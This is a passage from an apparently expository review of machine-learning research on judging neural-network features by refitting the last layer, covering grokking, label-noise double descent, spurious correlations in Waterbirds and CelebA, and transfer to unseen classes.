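Chou and colleagues also found that the kernel's alignment was higher on training data than on test data. The gap was usually largest between memorisation and the start of generalisation, and then shrank. They conclude that the head's learning was biased towards the training examples until the features caught up.

However, the last-layer kernel doesn't include the head's weights, so the difference in alignment shows that the features group training examples by label better than they group new ones. This would bias the training of any new head, but because the bias comes from the features, the result doesn't show that the features were good and only needed a better head.

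The difference in alignment was much smaller in control networks that did not grok, but these often differed from the grokking networks in several ways. Each cell below gives the value for the grokking network, then for its control.

| Task and network | Output scale | Learning rate | Weight decay | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, fully connected | 1, 0.005 | 0.0005, 0.01 | 1, 1 | 3,164, 3,797 |
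| Addition, transformer | 2, 0.3 | 0.0005, 0.0033 | 1, 1 | 3,797, 3,797 |
| Permutations, fully connected | 1, 0.01 | 0.001, 0.001 | 1, 1 | 6,000, 10,800 |
| Permutations, transformer | 1, 0.1 | 0.001, 0.01 | 1, 0.01 | 5,760, 10,800 |
| Parity, fully connected | 1, 0.1 | 0.1, 1 | 0.01, 0.01 | 1,200, 5,000 |
| Parity, transformer | 1, 1 | 0.001, 0.0005 | 0.1, 0.01 | 1,000, 5,000 |

Five of the six controls had more training data, which by itself tends to speed up generalisation and bring training and test features closer together. The sixth, for the addition transformer, instead had a learning rate almost seven times as high, which also made its weights shrink almost seven times as fast.

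Chou and colleagues also tested frozen features on related tasks. They fitted probes on the features of networks trained to add two numbers, to predict the difference instead, and did the same for a variant of the permutation task. Late in training, features from the grokking networks gave higher test accuracy than those from the controls. They consider this result preliminary and do not identify its cause.

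### MNIST with 1,000 images

Networks trained on MNIST don't normally grok. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking by training on only 1,000 images and multiplying the initial weights by a constant greater than 1. They attribute the delay in generalisation to the weights, which start out too large for good generalisation and shrink slowly. They call this setup "a bit artificial" and suggest that MNIST depends little on feature learning, because even the raw pixels allow good accuracy.

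Chou and colleagues followed this recipe with a network that had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons each, and multiplied the initial weights by 6. The network fitted its training images early, but its test accuracy rose only after a long delay and ended at about 80%.

Two of the warning signs appeared before the delayed rise. The network's gap between training and test accuracy was much larger than the probe's, so part of the problem was in the final layer. Probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the features also seemed to be getting worse. Chou and colleagues therefore call this case spurious grokking.

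Neither measure is conclusive alone. A probe fitted only on the training data can get worse because the features memorise the training labels or change in scale, even if they lose no information. The rise in critical dimension makes a change of scale a less likely explanation, but the best direction in feature space may still have been as good as before. Refitting the head on some of the 59,000 unused training images would have shown whether the features had lost information.

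The settings may explain why the features got worse. The network has three layers of weights and no bias terms, so multiplying all its weights by 6 makes its initial outputs 216 times as large. The targets are 0 or 1, so training first has to cancel large random outputs on the 1,000 training images, and nothing ensures that they also cancel on other images. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting a network's initial output when they use a large α.

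Weight decay was also too weak to correct the initial scale. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.0002 and about a million updates, it would shrink the weights by only about 18%, but returning them to their usual scale requires a sixfold reduction. Any further shrinkage had to come from the gradient. This may be one reason the final accuracy was so low.

To show how badly the recipe limits learning, Chou and colleagues say that a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates classes by the widest margin, easily reaches nearly 98% on "the same task". They don't give a source or the training set size. Scores near 98% are typical of training on all 60,000 images, and support vector machines do noticeably worse with 1,000, so the comparison probably mixes the effect of the recipe with that of having less data. An accuracy of 80% is still poor, but the right benchmark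 is a support vector machine trained on the same 1,000 images.

The delay and both warning signs disappeared in the control, which used the standard initial weights. However, the control also had 10,000 training images and ran for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 200,000 in the grokking run. The problem is therefore absent under more ordinary conditions, but we can't tell from this control which change removed it.

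Other experiments suggest the initial scale matters most for the delay. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) reports grokking on 1,000 MNIST images with large initial weights but not with default ones, although the two runs also used different optimisers. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by changing only the output scale and adjusting the learning rate to match. None of these experiments measured whether the features had stopped deteriorating.

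### Probes at every layer

Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, applied a similar method to deeper networks and judged the features more favourably. Their networks had 4, 8 or 12 layers with 400 neurons each, and initial weights 8 times the usual size. They attached a new linear head to every layer, trained each head on the training images for a fixed number of steps, and tested it on other images.

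In the three runs of the 12-layer network with reported probe results, probe accuracy rose in all layers when the network's test accuracy rose. The rise in the earlier layers is better evidence that the features had improved, because a rise only at the last layer could have been a by-product of neural collapse, in which a refit on the training data alone has to agree with the network.

The two studies are compatible, because features can deteriorate during the delay and improve when it ends. The training also differed greatly. Fan and colleagues used at least 2,000 images in the experiments whose sizes they specify, and a weight decay of 0.01, which is 50 times that of Chou and colleagues. So even if the delayed rise was spurious in Chou and colleagues' network, it may not be in every MNIST network that groks.

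With 7,000 training images, the test accuracy of the 8-layer and 12-layer networks rose in two stages. Feature rank, the number of independent directions the features occupy, fell at first, then rose during the first stage and fell again during the second. The weight norm decreased smoothly and followed nearly the same curve for training sets of different sizes, even though the networks generalised at different times. Fan and colleagues conclude that feature rank is a better indicator of generalisation than the weight norm.

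This may not hold for other tasks. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports that on modular arithmetic, networks generalise long before their features compress to a low rank, and that the length of the lag depends on normalisation. It also warns that features measured at grokking may be temporary and differ from those of the converged network.

Fan and colleagues also found longer delays in deeper networks, but scaling up the initial weights affects deeper networks more. Without bias terms, multiplying every layer's weights by 8 makes the initial output 4,096 times as large in a four-layer network and about 69 billion times as large in a 12-layer one. The deeper networks may therefore have grokked more because they started further into the lazy regime.

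### Double descent with wrong labels

During a single training run, a network's test error can fall, rise and fall again. Researchers usually produce this form of double descent by making some training labels wrong, as He and colleagues did in their experiments on sparsity. Chou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels replaced by random incorrect ones.

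With noisy labels, the network's test accuracy rose, fell and then partly recovered. Measured against the true labels, the probe was more accurate than the network on both training and test images. While the network's test accuracy was falling, the critical dimension rose and the kernel's alignment with the labels fell, but probe accuracy only levelled off. The evidence that the features got worse is therefore weaker than on MNIST, where probe accuracy also fell.

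The control is also better than the one for MNIST. Removing the wrong labels while keeping the architecture, optimiser and data the same eliminated both the double descent and the warning signs. The effects were stronger with 20% wrong labels than with 10%.

It is less clear that the network's head was at fault. Chou and colleagues score the probe on the true labels but don't say which labels they fitted it to, and the interpretation of the probe gap depends on that choice.

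For example, suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and 20% of the training labels are wrong. The first feature is twice the true label. The second is a product of memorisation: it equals the given label on each training image and is +1 or −1 at random on new images. We can fit three heads to these features:

- A head fitted to the given labels without a penalty uses only the second feature. It agrees with 80% of the true training labels and is at chance on new images.
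- A head fitted to the true labels uses only the first feature and makes no errors.
- A ridge head fitted to the given labels also makes no errors, if λ is above about 1.8 and the squared error is averaged over the examples. The penalty favours the first feature because it is larger.

If Chou and colleagues fitted the probe to the true labels, they trained it on up to 10,000 corrected labels that the network never had. The probe's advantage would then show that the features still contained the true classes, but not that the network's head was a poor fit for its own training labels. If they fitted the probe to the same noisy labels as the network, its advantage would show that a head with stronger regularisation or earlier stopping could have avoided fitting many of the wrong labels. The head would be a clear source of the network's errors only in this second case.

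During the recovery, the kernel on the training images aligned better with the given labels than with the true ones. Chou and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels had come to dominate the head's updates. Their conclusion doesn't explain why test accuracy also improved during the recovery. The network may have fit the wrong labels using only features that are nearly inactive on new images, but none of the three measures tests this directly.

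### Relevance to ordinary training

In both cases, the unusual behaviour disappeared under more standard training. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that this is a general problem with research on grokking and double descent. Grokking appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets or after researchers greatly enlarge the initial weights, and suitable regularisation usually prevents double descent. In their view, even a correct explanation has little practical value if it applies only to such cases.

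Counting how many of a network's weights round to a prime number shows how easy such explanations are to find. The count uses no test labels, yet it closely follows test performance in one example of double descent and one of grokking. Since prime numbers are not a plausible cause of generalisation, a measure that follows test accuracy in a few chosen runs does not necessarily explain it.

The measures in *Two Speeds of Learning* have a better foundation, since each is mathematically connected to how well a linear head can separate the classes. Jeffares and van der Schaar also accept that unusual cases are useful for testing broader theories, and the gradual fall in critical dimension is evidence against the strict lazy-to-rich account. But Chou and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for their warning signs and tested them on only one MNIST recipe and one double-descent recipe. It remains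 unknown whether the signs can detect worsening features in ordinary training. Testing this would require fixing the thresholds in advance and checking the resulting warnings against refits on held-out data.

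## Refits against spurious correlations and on unseen classes

Refits on held-out data are routine in research on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in general. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds that Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a network can get most images right by recognising water or land.

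| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Researchers judge a classifier by its worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy among the four groups. They often use a second dataset, CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. Gender is the misleading cue, because blond men make up less than 1% of the training images.

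### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network on the unbalanced training set in the ordinary way. For both image datasets, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.
2. Freeze the features, discard the head, and compute the 2,048 features of each validation image. Standardise each feature.
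3. Draw a group-balanced subset of the validation images. It contains every image from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others, chosen at random. On Waterbirds this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
4. Fit a new head to the subset by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat the last two steps for ten random subsets and average the ten heads.

The strength of the penalty is chosen by fitting heads to half of the validation data and comparing their worst-group accuracy on the other half.

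Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

Kirichenko and colleagues chose an L1 penalty because there are nearly four times as many features as images in each Waterbirds subset. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA. But selecting neurons, as an L1 penalty does, may not be essential. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) used a fixed L2 penalty and drew balanced batches from all the refit data, so they didn't need averaging. Their worst-group accuracy was 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA.

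### Had the network learned to recognise birds?

The new head's high accuracy shows that the frozen features contain information about the birds. To test whether the original network was already using that information, Kirichenko and colleagues kept its own head and replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background improved from 38.4% to 94.0%.

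The network's score for a whole image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Its head therefore used the bird correctly, but the background could outweigh the bird when the two conflicted.

Pretraining on ImageNet may have supplied the bird features, so the researchers also trained small networks from random weights on Dominoes images. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed one of two digits, clothing items or objects that were harder to tell apart. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied entirely on the top and scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 99% for the harder digits.

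The control was a refitted head on a network trained only on the top halves, so its training never rewarded learning the harder digits. It still reached 92.5%, so most of the 99% could have come from general-purpose features. For clothes and objects, the control did about as well as the network trained on whole images. The evidence is stronger when the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of training images, because the refit then beat the control on all three datasets.

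Features can also be too poor for any new head to perform well. Without ImageNet pretraining, the refit raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the small training set of 4,795 images. On the much larger CelebA, the refit reached 85.0% without pretraining.

A further experiment tested whether ImageNet classifiers could rely more on shape and less on texture. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 predicted the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Refitting its final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

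### Why the minority images should be fresh

Kirichenko and colleagues also drew the balanced refit data from the training set. In one version, the network had already trained on all of it. In another, they withheld the minority groups from the network's training and used them only for the refit. The table gives worst-group accuracy, including for two text datasets. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and the task in CivilComments is to judge whether a comment is toxic.

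| Dataset | Network's own head | Refit on validation data | Refit on training data | Refit on training data, minority groups withheld from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% |

On CelebA, withholding the blond men from the network's training lowered its worst-group accuracy to 21.7% but raised the refit's from 80.7% to 89.0%. A likely reason is memorisation, as in the two-feature classifier from the first section. If the network has memorised individual blond men, a head fitted to their features can fit their labels with little use of hair colour, even when the groups are balanced.

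### Comparing networks by their refits

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used deep feature reweighting to measure networks' features. They gave every network the same kind of balanced refit so that they could compare the features without the influence of the original heads.

Some training methods are designed to protect minority groups. The best known, group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After the final layer was refitted, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points after the refit, which indicates that these methods had mainly improved the final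 layer.

Weight decay also affected mainly the final layer. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest afterwards.

The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of the satellite image and chest X-ray datasets. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after the refit rose roughly in line with the original network's average accuracy. ConvNext, a recent convolutional network with large-scale pretraining, had the best worst-group accuracy, with 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

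However, these scores do not show how much the networks learned from the benchmark. After a refit, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% when also trained on Waterbirds. A larger pretrained ConvNext reached 94.0% without using any Waterbirds training images, and further training raised this only to 94.3%. Its pretraining data included many of the same bird species. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. CelebA is more informative, because a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached just 73.1% there after a refit in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments.

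### Refits without balanced groups

Deep feature reweighting requires labels for the misleading attribute in the refit data. LaBonte and colleagues tested how much of the gain remains without those labels. They fitted new heads to held-out data in three ways: as collected, with equal weight for each class, and with equal weight for each group. The table compares these heads with ordinary class-balanced training on all the data. Its second and third columns show the share of the refit data that comes from one of the hardest groups, calculated from the group sizes.

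| Dataset and hard group | Share as collected | Share with balanced classes | Ordinary training | Refit, as collected | Refit, balanced classes | Refit, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 11% | 25% | 81.9% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.9% | 3.0% | 67.2% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments: toxic, mentions an identity group | 6.5% | 29% | 61.4% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
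| MultiNLI: entailment with a negation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 69.2% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

The class-balanced refit did almost as well as the group-balanced one on Waterbirds and CivilComments, without using any group labels, but fell well short of it on CelebA and MultiNLI. Each group's share of the data after class balancing may explain the difference. Within each class, the Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CivilComments, balancing the classes gives the hard group slightly more than an equal share. On CelebA, it leaves blond men at 3% of the data, and on MultiNLI it changes nothing because the classes are already balanced.

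LaBonte and colleagues started from balanced refit data and replaced some of the minority examples in each hard group with other examples from the same class. With only a quarter of the original minority examples, the refit still achieved 67% of the full gain, averaged over the four datasets.

LaBonte and colleagues also reported a "free lunch" from holding out a little of the training data. They split the available data at random, trained the network on 95% and refitted its head on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than when the network trained on all the data, although both parts had the same group imbalance. The method helped on every dataset except MultiNLI, and they could not explain the improvement.

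### Testing three explanations

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) began with a two-part hypothesis. First, neural collapse might pull each class's training features towards a mean dominated by the majority group, which would bias the head. Second, the features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so gradient descent could find a head that separates the classes by a wide margin, and such a head might treat the groups more equally.

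They found no support for either part. They measured collapse as the ratio of the variation within classes to the variation between class means. This ratio fell in the first few epochs but did not approach zero, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. It was also similar on training and held-out data.

The margin did not explain the gains either. The correlations between each group's smallest margin in the refit data and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the new heads were still far from the maximum-margin solution, so gradient descent had not produced the kind of head that the hypothesis required.

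Hill and colleagues then tested group balance directly on the same four datasets. They defined the group ratio as the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the network's training data and the refit data, and kept the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. The networks without a refit also trained on the data that the others had set aside, to make the comparison fair.

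The refit generally helped only when its data had a higher group ratio than the network's training data, and hurt when the ratio was lower. Refitting at a given ratio gave a similar worst-group accuracy to training the whole network at that ratio. The correlation between the two accuracies, averaged over the five ratios, was 0.93 on Waterbirds, nearly 1 on CivilComments, 0.80 on MultiNLI, and 0.74 on CelebA, where one of the five coefficients was only 0.35.

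The gain from refitting disappeared when the ratios were equal. This is stronger evidence against some other benefit of refitting than a high correlation, because the correlation would be just as high if every refit were ten points better than the matching network. In a separate test with the datasets' natural imbalance and no class balancing, the refit was either worse than ordinary training or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets.

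Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by showing the network examples from the smaller class more often, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse when the whole network is trained. A refit avoids this instability because it trains only a linear head on fixed features. Hill and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds gain to refit data that came from the better-balanced validation set. But this does not seem to explain why LaBonte and colleagues also reported a gain on Waterbirds when both parts of the split came from the training set.

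Other methods balance the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting (Qiu et al., 2023) gives more weight to held-out examples for which the network assigns a low probability to the correct class. Many of these examples belong to minority groups.

### What a gain from balanced data says about the features

A simple calculation shows how much the balance of the refit data can matter when the features stay the same. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. The first feature, which represents the bird, is y plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. The second, which represents the background, is +1 or −1 and equals y for 95% of the examples, as in Waterbirds. With plenty of data and no penalty, linear regression gives weights of 0.28 for the bird and 0.65 for the background. If the background equals y only half of the time, the weights are 0.67 for the bird and 0 for the background.

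| Examples whose background conflicts with the label | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 12.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 58% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 92% |

On data with 5% conflicting backgrounds, the first head has the lowest possible squared error and an average accuracy of 95%, compared with 92% for the last head. A refit on any amount of fresh data with the same imbalance would reproduce it. A few minority examples can produce much of the improvement, as the second row has a quarter as many conflicting examples as the last but about 62% of the gain.

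Group balance is therefore a confounder when we compare a network with its own refit. The difference between them combines the effects of a new head and better-balanced data, and Hill and colleagues' results suggest that the data account for most of it. This difference doesn't show that the network failed to find the best head for its training set.

A fair test of the features compares the refit with a whole network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one on a balanced version of Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 91.9%. The refit on features from unbalanced training reached 92.9%, so the imbalance had done little damage to the features. Balanced refitting data also doesn't confound Izmailov and colleagues' rankings, because all their networks received equally balanced refits.

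Hill and colleagues leave open why networks learn the relevant features when a misleading cue already predicts most labels, and how a refit on balanced data reweights those features and the cue in real networks. Neither question has a full theoretical answer yet.

### Neurons that mix the two kinds of information

In the calculation above, the bird and the background have separate features. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked for neurons that combine the two kinds of feature. They studied images of benign and malignant skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, while none of the malignant ones did.

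Deep feature reweighting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, making them the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by about 13 points, less than the 21-point gain on malignant lesions without a patch.

The new head gave zero weight to 96% of the neurons on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of an image activated individual neurons. Some discarded neurons responded mainly to patches, and some neurons with large weights responded only to the lesion. Other neurons that the head kept responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images that had one.

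A linear head can sometimes correct for a mixed neuron. If one neuron computes lesion + patch and another computes patch, subtracting the second from the first leaves the lesion. An L1 penalty discourages this because both neurons need large weights. If a neuron stops responding to the lesion whenever a patch appears, subtraction cannot restore the lesion signal, which must then come from other neurons. Le and colleagues chose their examples by inspection and acknowledge that heat maps may be inaccurate, so the examples do not establish how common such neurons are.

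### Information lost before the last layer

A refit can use only what reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that earlier layers may contain useful information that the network later discards. They joined the features of all layers into one list, selected the most useful ones with a group LASSO penalty on balanced data, and fitted a new head to the selected features. The table gives the mean worst-group accuracy and its reported spread over five runs. HAM10000 is another collection of skin images.

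| Dataset | Last layer only | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% ± 0.7 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.8 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.5 |

The evidence for lost information is weak. The gain on HAM10000 was smaller than the spread between runs, and accuracy on Waterbirds fell. The gain was clear only on CelebA, where the result with all layers was about the same as the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained from the last layer alone. Most of the features Hameed and colleagues selected also came from the later layers.

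Retraining earlier layers is another way to recover information they discard, but it requires more data. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last residual block from scratch on the balanced validation images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.0%, compared with 88.3% when they retrained only the last layer. Retraining every layer gave 77.8%. These results may reflect the small number of balanced images more than the quality of the earlier features.

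### Features for classes the network has never seen

Information that is useless for predicting the training labels may be essential for predicting others. To test this, researchers refit the head on classes absent from training. The original head has no weights for these classes, so the refit needs new labelled examples.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in the training classes that would predict a refit's accuracy on unseen classes, in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates and weight decay. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze the features and fitted linear probes to the classes of CIFAR-100, which do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10. Networks with nearly the same CIFAR-10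 accuracy could differ greatly in probe accuracy on the new classes.

The best predictors came from a formula for the critical dimension, the measure of separability that *Two Speeds of Learning* used to detect worsening features:

critical dimension = PD / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes. The effective dimension D measures how many directions the examples of a class vary in, and the effective radius R measures how widely they spread around their centre. Both depend mainly on the examples that matter for separating the classes. The utility Ψ ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed its classes more than is needed to separate them. Ψ approaches zero as each class collapses to a point.

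Halving D halves the critical dimension, which makes the training classes easier to separate. But networks with low D and low Ψ tended to do worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues interpret this as over-specialisation, in which the network keeps only the variation that its training classes need. The pattern applies only to networks that have already learned their training task well, since untrained networks also have a high D and generalise badly.

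They then tested the rule on 20 network architectures, each with two publicly available sets of ImageNet weights. The newer weights always had the higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 architectures, D and Ψ gave the same prediction about which set would transfer better. Across nine new datasets, this prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

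The advantage looks smaller when compared with always choosing the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), going by the published accuracies. The prediction favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and its seven additional successes all came from the one architecture where it favoured the newer weights. The newer weights may share some change in training that harms transfer, in which case the comparisons are far from independent. The CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence because they varied the training settings systematically.

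The rule also did not hold for corrupted versions of familiar images, such as noisy or pixellated ones. Chou and colleagues kept the network's own head for this test because the labels were the same as in training. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

Over-specialisation should matter less when the new classes resemble the old ones. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this using the theory of two-layer networks after one gradient step. As in the regression case, the step adds a term roughly proportional to (β·x)(β·x′) to the last-layer kernel, where β is the average of the training inputs weighted by their labels, +1 or −1. For two unseen classes with means μ₁ and μ₂, the inner product of their average learned features is therefore proportional to (β·μ₁)(β·μ₂).

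This product determines how the classes cluster. For two examples of the same class it becomes (β·μ)², so a class clusters more tightly if its mean lies further along β in either direction. Two unseen classes move apart if their means lie in opposite directions along β, because the product is then negative. If their means lie in the same direction, the network assigns both to the same training class, and their features become more alike. If a class mean is orthogonal to β, training contributes almost nothing to that class's average features, and the random initial features dominate.

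Yoo and colleagues found the same tendencies in deeper networks trained on images of cars, birds, products and clothing. They measured clustering by how often an image's nearest neighbour in feature space belonged to the same unseen class. In 29 of 32 experiments, clustering was better when the training and test classes came from the same domain. Adding related ImageNet classes to the training set improved clustering for cars and birds in networks trained from scratch, but adding all of ImageNet did not clearly improve it further. Removing unseen classes that the network confused with the same training class improved the score by 2.3 percentage points more, on average, than removing the same number at random.

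These experiments fit no new head, so they do not measure how well a refit would do. Nearest neighbours depend on every direction in feature space, whereas a linear head can ignore directions that do not help. Even in the one-step theory, random features let a ridge refit learn linear functions of the input. With enough labelled examples, a refit could therefore separate two unseen classes whose means differ only in directions orthogonal to β, even though the gradient step did not move them further apart.
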